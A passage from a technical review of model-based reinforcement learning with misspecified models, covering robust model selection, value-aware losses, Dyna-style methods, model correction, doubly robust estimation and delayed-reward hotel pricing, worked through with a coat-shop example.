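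where y is the observed outcome, and W(x) is 1 if f and g differ by at least τ at x and 0 otherwise. The threshold is 3ε, or 0.3 coats in the example. The two sales models differ by only 0.1 at the common prices, so the comparison ignores those days. At the rare price, the second model has the larger error and loses. Its perfect record elsewhere no longer helps it.

The proof has three steps. Call the family member that is within ε of the truth everywhere the good model.

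1. Wherever a rival differs from the good model by 3ε or more, the rival is at least 2ε from the truth. The good model therefore wins every such comparison, given enough data.
2. With enough data, the observed comparisons are close to the true ones for all rivals at once. The good model's worst result is then about zero.
3. The chosen model's worst result is no higher than the good model's, so it can't lose to the good model by much. That is only possible if the two rarely differ by 3ε or more, which puts the chosen model within 4ε of the truth at nearly all inputs.

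The squared error under the new policy is then at most 17ε², plus an estimation error that still grows with C but shrinks with more data. The worst case for least squares is Cε², so the new guarantee is better only if C is above 17.

The theorem also rests on strong assumptions: the expected outcome at each input does not change, C is finite, and one model is nearly right at every input. If the best model is accurate only on average over the log, no method that picks a member of the family can rule out amplification. The theorem covers a finite list of candidates, and the optimisation appears intractable for large lists because the filter W switches abruptly between 0 and 1. Amortila and colleagues report no experiments.

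For the coat shop with the bargain hunters, the guarantee is too loose to help. The logit with the smallest worst-case error predicts a 70%, 50% and 30% chance of a sale at the three prices, and is off by 10 percentage points at each. Suppose the shop charged $100 on 1% of the logged days and split the rest evenly between $60 and $80. An ordinary fit to unlimited data then predicts about an 11% chance of a sale at $100, which is 29 points too low, while the guarantee allows errors of up to 40 points.

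Amortila and colleagues also use the filter in an offline method that learns Q-functions, where ε bounds the error in how well the candidates can match the learning targets. With the filter, the bound on the permanent loss is proportional to ε/(1 − γ) instead of ε√C/(1 − γ), which is a tenfold difference at C = 100, ignoring constants. This bound requires the data to cover every policy the candidate Q-functions can produce. Under a weaker kind of coverage, which only limits how much average prediction errors grow between the data and a policy, amplification is unavoidable by earlier lower bounds.

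### Models that are badly wrong in a few places

Being nearly right in every state is a demanding requirement for a model, since many models work well in most states and fail badly in a few.

Researchers already knew that policy-based methods can tolerate this. These methods estimate a policy's return by running it and adding up the rewards, so errors in states the policy rarely visits have little effect on the estimate. However, they need fresh data for each new policy. The most efficient of them needs a number of samples proportional to 1/x³ to come within a small distance x of the best return, compared with 1/x² for value-based and model-based methods.

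*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) proves that value-based and model-based methods can be similarly robust and keep their faster rate. The proof assumes that for every policy, the error averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits is at most ζ. Total regret over K episodes is at most proportional to √K + ζK, up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the episode length and the complexity of the model family. The average loss per episode therefore falls to a level set by ζ, even if the model is completely wrong in some states.

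The algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, with an extra allowance for misspecification. Without the allowance, it might discard the most accurate model available. From the models it keeps, it plans with the one that predicts the highest return, then collects new data. If ζ is unknown, a second algorithm repeatedly halves its guess of ζ and stops when the estimated returns jump.

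The assumption is stricter than requiring a small average error, because it also limits the average fourth power of the error to ζ⁴, which gives rare large errors much more weight. If the error is 1 on 1% of a policy's steps and 0 on the rest, the average error is 0.01, but ζ must be at least 0.32. The assumption must also hold for bad policies, and the learner must be able to gather new data.

A fixed dataset requires a different approach. Dong, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2022), in *Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Local Misspecification*, ask only that for each good policy, some model in the family is accurate where that policy goes. Different policies can use different models. Write e(π) for the smallest average share of misplaced probability that any model achieves over the states and actions π visits. Write u(π) for the share of π's visits that fall where the data are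 too thin, meaning that the density ratio exceeds a set limit. The chosen policy's real return is at least

J(π) − 6 V_max e(π)/(1 − γ)² − V_max u(π)/(1 − γ)

for every candidate policy π, where V_max = R_max/(1 − γ) is the largest possible value. Further terms account for finite data, an imperfect estimate of the data distribution and errors in the value functions used to test the models.

The bound's constants are so large that, at γ = 0.9, the model-error term alone exceeds V_max unless e(π) is below about 0.17%. So the bound is more useful for showing where accuracy matters than for predicting a return.

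To choose a policy, the algorithm scores every pair of a policy and a model by taking the policy's return in the model and subtracting two penalties. The first measures how badly the model predicts next-state values on logged data, reweighted to resemble the states the policy visits. The second grows with the share of the policy's visits that the data barely cover. The first penalty compares each model with real outcomes, unlike a penalty for disagreement within an ensemble.

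### Why fitting first and planning second can fail

Most model-based methods fit one model and then look for the best policy in it. Dong and colleagues give an example in which this fails even with unlimited data on every state and action.

Suppose an agent enters one of ten rooms and then presses one of ten buttons. Only the button with the same number as the room leads to a reward. In every model in the family, however, a given button works equally well in all rooms. However the model is fitted, its predictions are therefore the same for every room, so the planner picks a room at random and presses the button with the highest predicted reward. It succeeds at most one time in ten, losing at least 90% of the achievable return.

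Yet for each room, the family includes a model that accurately predicts the effect of pressing the correct button there. An algorithm that chooses the policy and the model together can pair "enter room 3 and press button 3" with a model that is accurate along that path, even though it is wrong about room 7, which the policy never enters.

One of the method's two versions had the highest average return on four of five simulated-robot datasets. Each comparison used only five random seeds, and the results overlapped widely.

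Newer theory extends misspecification to agents that pay a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as in the post-training of language models. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, study the objective

expected reward − (1/η) KL(π, π_ref)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy π and the reference policy π_ref. For one-step decisions, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(η × reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the estimated rewards are off by at most ζ, no action's probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ηζ), or 22% when ηζ = 0.1. The penalty therefore prevents small reward errors from causing an abrupt change of policy.

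Hong and colleagues prove regret bounds with an explicit term for misspecification. These bounds again require accuracy at every state and action, but in sequential problems this applies only to the learning targets that arise during training. Their theorem for sequential problems also assumes that the algorithm's confidence bounds hold, and the learner collects new data throughout.

### When the likeliest model gives the worse policy

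If every available model is wrong, the one that best predicts the logged data may not lead to the best decisions, a problem called *objective mismatch*.

The coat shop's log in which the price was $100 on 1% of days is an example. The maximum likelihood logit underestimates sales at $100 so badly that the shop charges $80 for its last coat. The logit that predicts 70%, 50% and 30% fits the log worse but leads to the best price, $100.

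One solution is to treat the model as just an indirect way of describing a policy, and to judge it by the return that policy earns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues compute the best policy for a given setting of the model's parameters, estimate that policy's real return from logged data, and adjust the parameters to raise the estimate.

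One way to estimate a policy's return is to stitch logged transitions into artificial episodes. The program starts at the initial state, computes the policy's action and finds the logged transition with the most similar state and action. It then repeats this from the state where that transition ended, never using the same transition twice. This works only if the log contains transitions close to those the policy would produce.

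In the mountain car problem, a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. Joseph and colleagues added a rock that the model family couldn't represent, and included data from a second valley with different dynamics. After 500 episodes of data, their method reached the goal in about 135 steps, close to the 120 steps with the true dynamics. With the maximum likelihood model, the car never reached the goal within the 500-step limit. A flexible model with a separate entry for each small region of states needed several thousand episodes to do as well as their method.

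They also ran a physical experiment in which a plate had to stay upright against flowing water. They had about 45 minutes of data from poor controllers, and their model described an ordinary pole on a cart, with no water. When they fit the model by maximum likelihood, the resulting controller kept the plate upright for about 0.8 seconds on average. When they instead chose the same model's parameters by estimated return, the controller kept it upright for the full 10 seconds in all ten trials.

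The method is guaranteed to find the best model in the family if data are infinitely dense and computation is unlimited. Joseph and colleagues also state that with limited data it does no worse than maximum likelihood in expectation, but this is doubtful because their bound only limits the average error in the estimated return of a given policy. The search picks the highest of many noisy estimates, which tends to be too high (the winner's curse). Doubly robust estimates, which combine a model with reweighted real outcomes, are another way to score candidate policies.

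### Fitting the values instead of the states

Value-aware losses keep the usual procedure of fitting a model first but change what counts as an error. For a given state and action, the loss is

max over V of | Σ P̂(s′) V(s′) − Σ P(s′) V(s′) |

where P̂ is the model, P is the real environment and V ranges over a set of plausible value functions. If the model is wrong about whether a red or a blue coat will sell, and both colours are worth the same, the loss is zero. A small model can then use its few parameters for distinctions that affect the return.

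The original value-aware loss still averages over the log, so an error on 1% of days counts for 1% even if the new policy meets it every day. Voloshin, Jiang and Yue (2021), in *Minimax Model Learning*, correct this by adding weights:

L(w, V, P̂) = average over the log of w(s, a) [ Σ P̂(x | s, a) V(x) − V(s′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states x, and s′ is the next state in the log. They choose the model that minimises the largest |L| over a set of weights w and a set of value functions V.

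The formula comes from an exact identity. Suppose the rewards are known, V is a policy's value function in the model, and w is the policy's real discounted visit frequency for each state-action pair divided by that pair's frequency in the log. Then γL equals the policy's return in the model minus its real return. This w is unknown in advance, so the method minimises the worst-case loss over the chosen sets of functions. If the sets contain the right functions for every candidate model, the error in a policy's estimated return is at most γ times the minimised loss. The regret from using the best policy in the fitted model is at most twice that bound, provided the sets also contain the functions for the policies involved.

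In a pole-balancing test, the minimax model estimated a policy's return with nearly ten times less error than maximum likelihood. Voloshin and colleagues also trained policies for an inverted pendulum, combining each fitted model with a cutoff for unknown states. With little data, the minimax models produced good policies, while maximum likelihood and the original value-aware loss produced policies worse than the one that had collected the data.

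Dong and colleagues object that the minimax fit can be too conservative because it penalises a model for errors under any weights in the set, including those of policies nobody would choose. In a simple control problem where each candidate model was right in only part of the state space, the minimax fit led to a worse policy, while their joint method found the best one. Shrinking the set of weights makes the fit less conservative, but if the smaller set leaves out the weights of the policy eventually used, the guarantee no longer applies to that policy. In the building with ten rooms, no choice of weights helps, because no single model is good enough.

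### How predicting rewards can favour a wrong model

The MuZero loss doesn't require choosing sets of functions. The simplified form that Jiang analyses starts from a logged state, replays the logged actions in the model and compares the predicted rewards with the real ones. The predicted states don't have to be right.

Jiang's counterexample for random environments has two steps. A coin toss puts the agent in state A or state C. In A, left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. An agent that looks at the state can therefore always get a reward of 1. In a wrong model, the agent goes to a third state, B, where both actions give ½.

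When the logged actions are random, the true model has a higher loss than the wrong one. The true model simulates its own coin toss, which matches the real one only half the time, so its expected squared error is ½. The wrong model always predicts ½ and is always off by ½, so its squared error is ¼. Minimizing the loss therefore selects the wrong model even with unlimited data, and that model estimates the best policy's value as ½ instead of 1.

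Deterministic environments have a different problem. In another of Jiang's examples, the agent goes left or right H times, and the reward is 1 if the last action is left and 0 if it is right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for going right every time. An agent that trusted this model would go right every time and get no reward. If the logged actions are random, the loss can reveal the mistake only in an episode where the agent always went right. With 30 steps, that happens about once in a billion episodes, even though the log covers each real state and action well. Maximum likelihood would rule out the model quickly because the model also predicts the wrong next states.

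Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) that the problem with randomness affects a family of value-aware losses, including MuZero's. When a random model is trained on its own samples, the expected loss contains an extra term, the variance of the model's predicted values. Minimising the loss therefore favours models with too little randomness, even if the data cover everything. They call such losses *uncalibrated*.

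The remedy is to draw several next states from the model, estimate how much their randomness adds to the loss and subtract it. This is possible because a program can sample its own model any number of times. In the coin-toss example, subtracting the variance gives both models a loss of ¼, so the loss no longer favors the wrong model but still doesn't identify the right one.

MuZero also trains its value function with this loss, and Voelcker and colleagues prove that this can give wrong values even when the model is perfect. The loss compares the value of a simulated state with the outcome from a different real state reached from the same starting point, so it makes the values of different states more alike. Voelcker and colleagues recommend using the corrected loss only for the model and learning the values separately, as usual.

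A deterministic model has no variance, so the bias in model learning does not arise. Such a model can be enough even in a random environment. If values change continuously across a connected set of states, the value of some state equals the average value of the possible next states, and the model can predict that state.

In 1,000 small random problems, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except when the environment was almost deterministic. On simulated robots, the correction clearly improved MuZero-style training of a humanoid but made little difference for a dog. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones for the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. The best humanoid results, however, came from a deterministic model trained with the uncorrected value-aware loss and a separately learned value function.

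## Letting a model assist value learning

Better ways of fitting a model of the wrong form can reduce its errors but not eliminate them. An agent that also has real experience can learn its values from both the model and that experience. How much of the model's error remains in those values depends on where the model is used in the learning target.

In the targets below, a hat marks every quantity that comes from the model. The main example is the coat shop with bargain hunters among its customers, one coat left and a fixed price of $100. The true chance of a sale is 40%, but the logit model predicts 33%. Keeping the price at $100 is worth $86.96 in reality and $83.12 in the model.

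### Mixing in imagined experience

The oldest method of this kind is Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990. After each real step, the agent updates its values with the observed transition and then updates its model. Next, it draws some imagined transitions from the model and applies the same correction to its values. It therefore trains on two kinds of target:

- real: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)
- imagined: r̂ + γ max Q(ŝ′, a′)

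Using a model to assist value learning can save a lot of real experience. In a maze problem in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, Q-learning needed 531,000 steps to find an optimal policy, while Dyna needed 62,000 but used about six times as much computation. The maze was deterministic, so one visit was enough to learn a transition exactly.

A wrong model leaves a permanent error. Suppose a share m of the training transitions is imagined, in every state and for every action. With a table of values and unlimited data, the values settle at those of a blended environment whose transition probabilities are (1 − m)P + mP̂, with rewards blended in the same way. For the last coat, this gives:

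| Imagined share | Blended chance of a sale | Learned value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | $86.96 | $0 |
| 5% | 39.65% | $86.79 | $0.17 |
| 50% | 36.5% | $85.18 | $1.78 |
| 95% | 33.35% | $83.34 | $3.61 |
| 100% | 33% | $83.12 | $3.83 |

More sales data do not change these numbers, but a smaller imagined share does. An agent could therefore start with a large share to learn quickly, then reduce it to zero.

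### Why short rollouts only limit the damage

Model-Based Policy Optimization (MBPO), from 2019, is a popular modern version of Dyna. According to Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024), MBPO trains an ensemble of networks to predict next states and rewards. It picks real states from the agent's past experience, starts a short rollout from each, and adds the imagined transitions to the real ones. By default, 95% of each training batch is imagined. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a model-free method, then learns from the mixture.

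Like the offline methods that Sims and colleagues studied, MBPO stops each rollout early to keep prediction errors from compounding. It also uses the model mostly near the data, where the model is likely to be most accurate.

But even a one-step rollout ends with a learned value, Q(ŝ′, a′). The agent learned that value from other one-step rollouts, which contain the same model error. The error therefore recurs at every step, as in the simulation lemma. If the coat shop trained only on one-step rollouts, it would value the last coat at $83.12, the same as if it had simulated each run until the coat sold.

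*Model-based value expansion* limits the damage differently, by always using a real first step. The agent observes r and s′, simulates H more steps from s′ and uses the target

r + γ r̂₁ + … + γᴴ r̂_H + γᴴ⁺¹ Q(ŝ_H, a)

where a is the policy's action in the last imagined state. Suppose the shop's value estimates all start at zero. Without the model, the average target for the last coat is at first only $40, today's expected revenue. With five imagined steps it is $81, so the first updates already point close to the true value. The final value is worse, though. It settles at $84.97 with five imagined steps and $85.74 with one, while ordinary learning eventually reaches $86.96. A long expansion is therefore most useful early in training, when the learned values are less accurate than the model.

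### Using only the parts of a model that are known

Sometimes an agent knows part of its environment exactly. Suppose the shop knows from a contract that its supplier replaces the coat with probability one half after each sale, but doesn't know the chance of a sale. *Integrating a Partial Model into Model Free Reinforcement Learning* (Tamar, Di Castro and Meir, 2012) shows how to use such knowledge without a complete model.

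Call the next states whose relative probabilities are known the set K. Here they are "sold and replaced" and "sold and not replaced". For a fixed policy, the target is

- r + γ Σ p̂(y) V(y), summed over the states y in K, if the observed next state is in K
- r + γ V(s′) otherwise

where p̂(y) is the known probability of y given that the next state is in K. If the shop sells its coat, it ignores whether the supplier actually replaced it and uses the average of the two outcomes.

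Suppose the replaced coat is worth $100, an empty shop is worth nothing, and an unsold coat is worth $80. With a 40% chance of a sale, the value of the next state has a mean of $68 and a variance of 1,216. Replacing the two outcomes of a sale with their average of $50 keeps the mean at $68 but reduces the variance to 216. In general, the variance falls by the probability of landing in K times the variance within K.

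If the known probabilities are exact, the values converge to the same point with or without the partial model. Tamar and colleagues prove that the partial model makes the final values fluctuate less around that point when the agent uses a table of values and a constant step size. The agent can also use a larger step size to reach the same accuracy sooner. If the step size shrinks to zero, the fluctuations disappear even without the partial model, so the model helps less.

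If the supplier really replaces only 40% of coats, the average after a sale should be $40 instead of $50. Since a sale happens 40% of the time, the average next-state value is $4 too high. Real deliveries never correct this error, because the shop replaces each observed outcome with its assumed average. The shop still learns the chance of a sale from real data, so an error in one part of the model doesn't affect the other probabilities.

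Tamar and colleagues also bound the lasting error, but only loosely. At γ = 0.9, with two states in K and an error of 0.01 percentage points in each probability, their bound allows values to be about 4% off, while the argument behind the simulation lemma gives a limit of about 0.2%.

### Gains that vanished on another benchmark

MBPO became known for its results on OpenAI Gym, a set of test problems that includes simulated robots. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared it with SAC on six Gym tasks and on 15 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine and has similar robots. They used one-step rollouts, so compounding error over longer rollouts could not affect the results.

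MBPO learned faster than SAC in Gym, but in six of the 15 DeepMind tasks it never improved on its initial random policy, while SAC learned all six. Aligned Latent Models, which has a different design but also trains on imagined data, showed the same pattern. When the task was to make a simulated humanoid stand up, even a small share of imagined data severely reduced the return.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also replaced the learned model with the true simulator. MBPO then improved in the tasks where it had failed completely, so model error was an important cause of those failures. But even with the true simulator, MBPO didn't consistently beat SAC. MBPO makes 20 updates per real step where SAC makes one, and networks can lose some of their ability to learn after so many updates. Periodically resetting the networks helped MBPO on some tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better.

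They concluded that the gap between the benchmarks was fundamental. Their own follow-up makes this look too strong. In *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), they traced much of the failure to two ordinary choices in how MBPO fits its model:

- One network predicts both the next state and the reward, without putting them on a common scale. On the humanoid task, errors in the state dominated the training loss, and the network predicted rewards close to zero.
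- The network predicts the change in the state instead of the next state itself. On the humanoid task, this made its predictions much more uncertain.

The reward error was especially harmful because 95% of the batch was imagined. If the imagined rewards are zero, the average reward in training is 5% of the true average, and a policy whose true value is 100 is estimated at about 5, even if the predicted transitions are correct.

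Rescaling the model's two kinds of output separately and predicting the next state directly let MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the follow-up counts as failures, while keeping its advantage in Gym. Both changes were needed. The other two tasks involve a one-legged hopper with a contact sensor. The sensor's readings jump, and the model's bell-shaped predictions fit those jumps poorly. Removing the sensor let the repaired method match SAC on one of the two tasks.

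Surprisingly, a repaired learned model did better against SAC than a perfect model had, though the two experiments used different sets of tasks. The diagnosis also relies heavily on the humanoid task, with one to three runs per setting. Still, the follow-up shows that Dyna-style learning can fail because of a correctable mistake in the model.

Checks for uncertainty did not catch that mistake. Two methods derived from MBPO discard imagined transitions that look unreliable, and one of them also penalises uncertain rewards. Both failed on the humanoid task until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil applied the same fix to the methods' models.

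### Five percent instead of 95

*MAD-TD* (Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues, 2024) uses much less model data, to address a specific weakness of model-free learning. The target r + γQ(s′, a′) depends on the value of the action a′ that the current policy takes in state s′. If only older policies have visited s′, the agent may never have tried a′ there and so have no observed outcome to correct its estimated value. The policy also favours actions whose values are overestimated.

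Voelcker and colleagues measured this in a model-free agent controlling a simulated dog. Its Q-function was considerably less accurate for the current policy's actions than for other transitions like those in its data. The Q-function also overestimated more as the agent made more updates per real step.

Their method replaces 5% of each batch with imagined transitions. Each one starts in a real state but uses the current policy's action, π(s), and has the target

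r̂ + γ Q(ŝ′, π(ŝ′))

The agent makes eight updates per real step, without the periodic resets that similar methods need. On the hardest DeepMind Control tasks, it matched or outperformed strong earlier methods.

The 5% is an average over the whole batch. For an action that appears nowhere in the real data, all the direct evidence comes from the model, so the action's estimated value contains the full model error. That error shrinks only when the agent tries the action and collects real outcomes. Voelcker and colleagues expect the error to be worth accepting because a slightly wrong value does less harm than one that keeps growing.

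### Using real data to remove the model's error

All these methods leave some of the model's error in the target. Rakhsha, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Operator Splitting Value Iteration*, instead use real data to cancel it. They plan in the model but change its rewards to

r̄(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ [ Σ P(s′) V(s′) − Σ P̂(s′) V(s′) ]

where V is the current value estimate. The part in brackets is the difference between the true average value of the next state and the model's prediction of it. The agent solves the model with these rewards, gets a new V, recalculates the rewards and repeats. When V is the true value function, the correction exactly offsets the model's error, so planning in the wrong model returns the true values.

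For the last coat, the true expected revenue is $40 a day. The logit predicts a 67% chance that the coat stays in stock, but the true chance is 60%. The corrected reward is therefore 40 − 0.063V. The table compares this method with ordinary value iteration, which repeatedly replaces V by its average target, 40 + 0.54V. All three columns start from V = 0, and the true value is $86.96.

| Round | No model | Corrected model, predicts 33% sales | Corrected model, predicts 10% sales |
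|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40.0 | $100.8 | $211 |
| 2 | $61.6 | $84.8 | −$89 |
| 3 | $73.3 | $87.3 | $336 |
| 4 | $79.6 | $86.9 | −$268 |

With the logit, the error shrinks by 84% per round, compared with 46% without a model. When the model predicts a 10% chance of a sale, each correction overshoots by more than the last and the values diverge. In this example, the method is slower than ordinary value iteration if the predicted chance is below about 22%, and diverges below about 14%. Overestimating the chance of a sale never makes the method slower than having no model.

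In general, the method is guaranteed to be faster than value iteration if the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities add up to less than 1 − γ in every state. This allows the model to misplace less than 5% of the probability at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.5% at γ = 0.99. If the agent is also choosing its policy, the condition must hold for every policy it encounters. The condition isn't necessary, since the logit misplaces 7% and still works well. "Faster" means that the agent consults the real environment fewer times, and planning in the model isn't counted.

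The version for sampled data, OS-Dyna, learns the corrected reward from observed transitions:

r̄(s, a) ← r̄(s, a) + α [ r + γ V(s′) − γ Σ P̂(x) V(x) − r̄(s, a) ]

where α is a step size and x runs over the model's possible next states. In a grid of 36 cells with a deliberately blurred model, OS-Dyna found the best policy faster than Q-learning. Ordinary Dyna never found it.

### Correcting the predictions themselves

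A model can also mislead planning less if its next-state probabilities have the right average values. Rakhsha, Kemertas and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Entropy Model Correction in Reinforcement Learning*, choose a few functions φᵢ of the state and estimate their true average after each action from real data. They then replace the model's prediction with the distribution that matches those averages and is otherwise as close as possible to the model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It has the form

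q(s′) ∝ P̂(s′) exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(s′) )

with the numbers λᵢ chosen to make the averages match.

Suppose three next states are worth $0, $50 and $100, with true probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. The true average is $70, but a model that assigns equal probability to all three gives $50. If φ is the value itself, the correction changes the model's probabilities to about 15%, 29% and 55%. These are still wrong, but they give the correct average of $70, and the learning target depends only on that average.

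The agent doesn't know the true values in advance, so it uses its own earlier value functions as the φᵢ. It plans in the corrected model, adds the resulting value function to the set, drops the oldest and repeats. For a fixed policy and exact averages, the value error after each round is at most

√2 γ/(1 − γ) × ε × (the largest gap between V and the best weighted sum of the φᵢ)

where ε is the square root of the model's largest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Without the correction, the last factor would be the size of V itself. Model error now affects only the part of the value function that the earlier ones can't reproduce.

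If the model is accurate enough, the gap shrinks every round and the values converge to the true ones. At γ = 0.9, this guarantee requires a divergence below about 0.006 unless the earlier value functions are already a good basis. The logit's prediction of 33% has a divergence of 0.011, which is above that limit. With a worse model, the values of a fixed policy may never converge to the true ones, but the error bound still holds in every round, so they can't diverge as they can with operator splitting.

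Errors in the estimated averages add another term to the bound. If the averages are noisy, the agent should match them only approximately and stay closer to the model. In the sampled version, it also waits to use a new value function until it has enough data to estimate that function's averages.

On the same kind of small grid, the method converged within a few rounds even with an extremely blurred model, and with two or three functions it clearly outperformed Q-learning, Dyna and OS-Dyna. Neither paper tests neural networks. The experiments with sampled data drew the state and action for each observation at random, so every action in every state received real data, which is more even coverage than an agent gets by following its own policy.

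### Two chances to be right

*Doubly robust* estimation corrects a model with real outcomes and weights. Suppose a shop observes features x of each day, such as the weather, and charges a price a. It wants the average revenue of a policy π, using a log in which it charged many different prices. Write f̂(x, a) for the model's predicted revenue, y for the actual revenue, and μ̂(a | x) for the assumed probability that the shop chose price a on such a day. The estimate is the average over the log of

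f̂(x, π(x)) + w [ y − f̂(x, a) ]

where w is 1/μ̂(a | x) if the logged price is the one π would choose, and 0 otherwise. This is the survey statisticians' correction again.

To find the bias, take all days with the same features. Let m be the true expected revenue of the policy's price, f̂ the prediction for it, μ the true probability that the shop charged it and μ̂ the assumed one. The correction is nonzero on a fraction μ of the days and then averages (m − f̂)/μ̂. The expected estimate is therefore

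f̂ + (μ/μ̂)(m − f̂)

Subtracting m gives the bias:

(f̂ − m)(1 − μ/μ̂)

The first factor is the model's error, and the second is the relative error in the probability. If either is zero, the bias is zero.

At a price of $100, the logit predicts revenue of $33 a day when the true figure is $40. Suppose the shop charged $100 on 20% of such days but believes it was 25%. The model alone gives an estimate $7 too low, and weighting real outcomes without a model gives one $8 too low, which is a 20% error. The doubly robust estimate is only $1.40 too low, because its bias is the product of the model's $7 error and the 20% weighting error. The overall bias is the average of these products over all kinds of days. If the shop knows its probabilities exactly, because a computer drew the prices at random, the bias disappears however bad the model is.

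For decisions over several steps, the same correction applies to each one. Working backwards from the last step, the target for a state is

V̂(s) + w [ r + γ V′ − Q̂(s, a) ]

where V′ is the corrected value of the next state. The weights multiply along the way. If the logged action agrees with the policy half the time, each matching ten-step episode gets a weight of 1,024, so a few episodes can determine the result.

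Rawat tested the one-step formula in a simulation with two features, x₁ and x₂, and a choice of whether to treat. Treatment raises the outcome by 2 + x₁. The correct model includes this interaction between treatment and x₁, and the wrong model assumes that treatment has the same effect on everyone. The table shows, for 1,000 observations, the bias and the root mean squared error (RMSE), which also includes random variation.

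| Estimate | Bias, correct model | RMSE, correct model | Bias, wrong model | RMSE, wrong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | −0.001 | 0.056 | −0.072 | 0.093 |
| Weighted outcomes only | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| Doubly robust | 0.003 | 0.065 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

With the wrong model, the correction nearly eliminates the bias but lowers the RMSE by only 18%, because the weights add noise. With the correct model, it raises the RMSE by 16%. Rawat describes the reduction in bias as two orders of magnitude, but 20 simulated datasets are too few to establish that, since the estimate of 0.002 has a standard error of about 0.017.

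The correction becomes more worthwhile with more data, because random variation shrinks but the model's bias doesn't. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that with fewer than about 450 observations, the model-only estimate would have the lower RMSE, even though the model is wrong. The simulation also used the true treatment probabilities, so it tested only one of the two ways the formula can be right.

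### Modelling only the effect of the decision

To choose an action, an agent only needs to know which option is better, not how good each one is. Medical statisticians use this to find treatment rules for patients who need a series of decisions. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2014) compares two approaches that both work backwards from the last decision but differ in what they have to model.

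A patient's expected outcome is h(x) + a C(x), where h(x) is the expected outcome without treatment, C(x) is the effect of treatment, and a is 1 with treatment and 0 without. The best rule is to treat when C(x) is positive.

Q-learning, in this field, means fitting a regression for the whole outcome, h and C together. If the model for h is wrong, the error can spill over into the estimate of C. A-learning, short for advantage learning, models only C and the probability μ(x) that a patient received treatment. In its simplest form, it looks for the C that makes

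[ a − μ(x) ] × [ y − a C(x) ]

average zero, both overall and when multiplied by functions of x. With the right C, the second bracket contains only h(x) and noise. Among patients with the same x, a − μ(x) averages zero, so h cancels out whatever its shape. The random price changes that Nambiar and colleagues used worked for the same reason.

Schulte and colleagues explain that A-learning can therefore be more robust than Q-learning, but it still requires the right form for C. In Rawat's simulation, C is 2 + x₁. A-learning that assumed a constant effect would recommend treatment for all patients, including those with x₁ below −2, whom treatment harms. If the model had instead omitted a curved effect of x₂ on the untreated outcome, A-learning would still have found the right rule. When the whole outcome model is correct, Q-learning usually gives more precise estimates because it uses more information.

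Both approaches assume that the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A trial that assigns treatment at random at every decision ensures this. Nobody can verify it from ordinary patient records.

### Corrections need relevant outcomes

The survey correction could not help the shop with the full warehouse, because the shop's log had no days at $80. The other corrections fail at that price too. The doubly robust estimate is just the logit's prediction, OS-Dyna never updates its corrected reward, and maximum-entropy correction has no observations to average. Schulte and colleagues point out that in medicine, too, the data can't show whether a rule should recommend a treatment to patients with a certain history if nobody with that history received it.

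Outcomes from before a shift can make the estimate worse. Suppose the chance of a sale at $100 falls from 40% to 10%, so expected revenue drops from $40 to $10 a day. The old logit predicts $33. Correcting it with the old log moves the estimate to $40, further from the truth, and a larger log only makes the shop more confident in that figure. To correct the model, the shop needs sales data from the new customers at the prices it is considering.

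## Hotel pricing with a choice model that estimates late revenue

A hotel sees real outcomes at the prices it charges, but some arrive late, because a guest who books today may still cancel, change rooms or not turn up. Shen and Jaillet simulated a hotel that learns of such changes 1 to 14 days after the booking. They used a fixed logit choice model to estimate the late revenue, so that the agent could learn from each booking immediately. They then tested the method under shifts within the logit family and with customers whose choices no logit model can describe.

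### Learning before the guest cancels

Suppose a guest books a room for $600 and can cancel for a full refund. The reward has two parts:

r = r_now + r_late

Here r_now is $600, and r_late is either 0 or −$600. If 30% of guests cancel, such a booking is worth $420 on average.

The usual approach is to hold each decision in a "maturity buffer" until its late revenue is known, then move it to the memory from which a DQN draws its training examples. Shen and Jaillet use this method as a baseline and call it MB-DQN. It is model-free; MB stands for "maturity buffer", not "model-based".

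The paper's own method, CA-DQN (for "choice-assisted"), doesn't wait for the late revenue to be known. Its choice model takes the details of a booking and gives the probabilities that the guest will keep it, modify it, cancel it or not show up. The program draws one of these outcomes at random, adds the resulting late revenue to r_now and stores the sum immediately. If the model gives a 20% chance of cancellation, the program stores $600 four times out of five and $0 otherwise, an average of $480. The real outcome never replaces the draw, so the $60 overestimate stays in the training data.

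Drawing a random outcome also makes the target as noisy as a real outcome would. The program could reduce this noise by storing the model's average of $480 instead. The choice model also stays frozen, although more real outcomes arrive every day. *Online Learning of Delayed Choices* (Bekci, 2024) instead develops an algorithm that keeps learning a logit's parameters from delayed choices while it decides what to offer.

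Waiting delays learning only slightly in this simulation. An episode lasts 14 days, so the waiting learner is at most about one episode behind, and the agents train for at least 82 episodes in most of the experiments. Any large difference between the two methods would therefore need a cause other than this delay.

### The bias floor and the speed of learning

The paper's main theorem covers a simpler agent with a table of Q-values. After t updates, it limits the error in those values to a constant times

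eᵣ/(1 − γ) + γ R_max eₚ/(1 − γ)² + √(log t / t)

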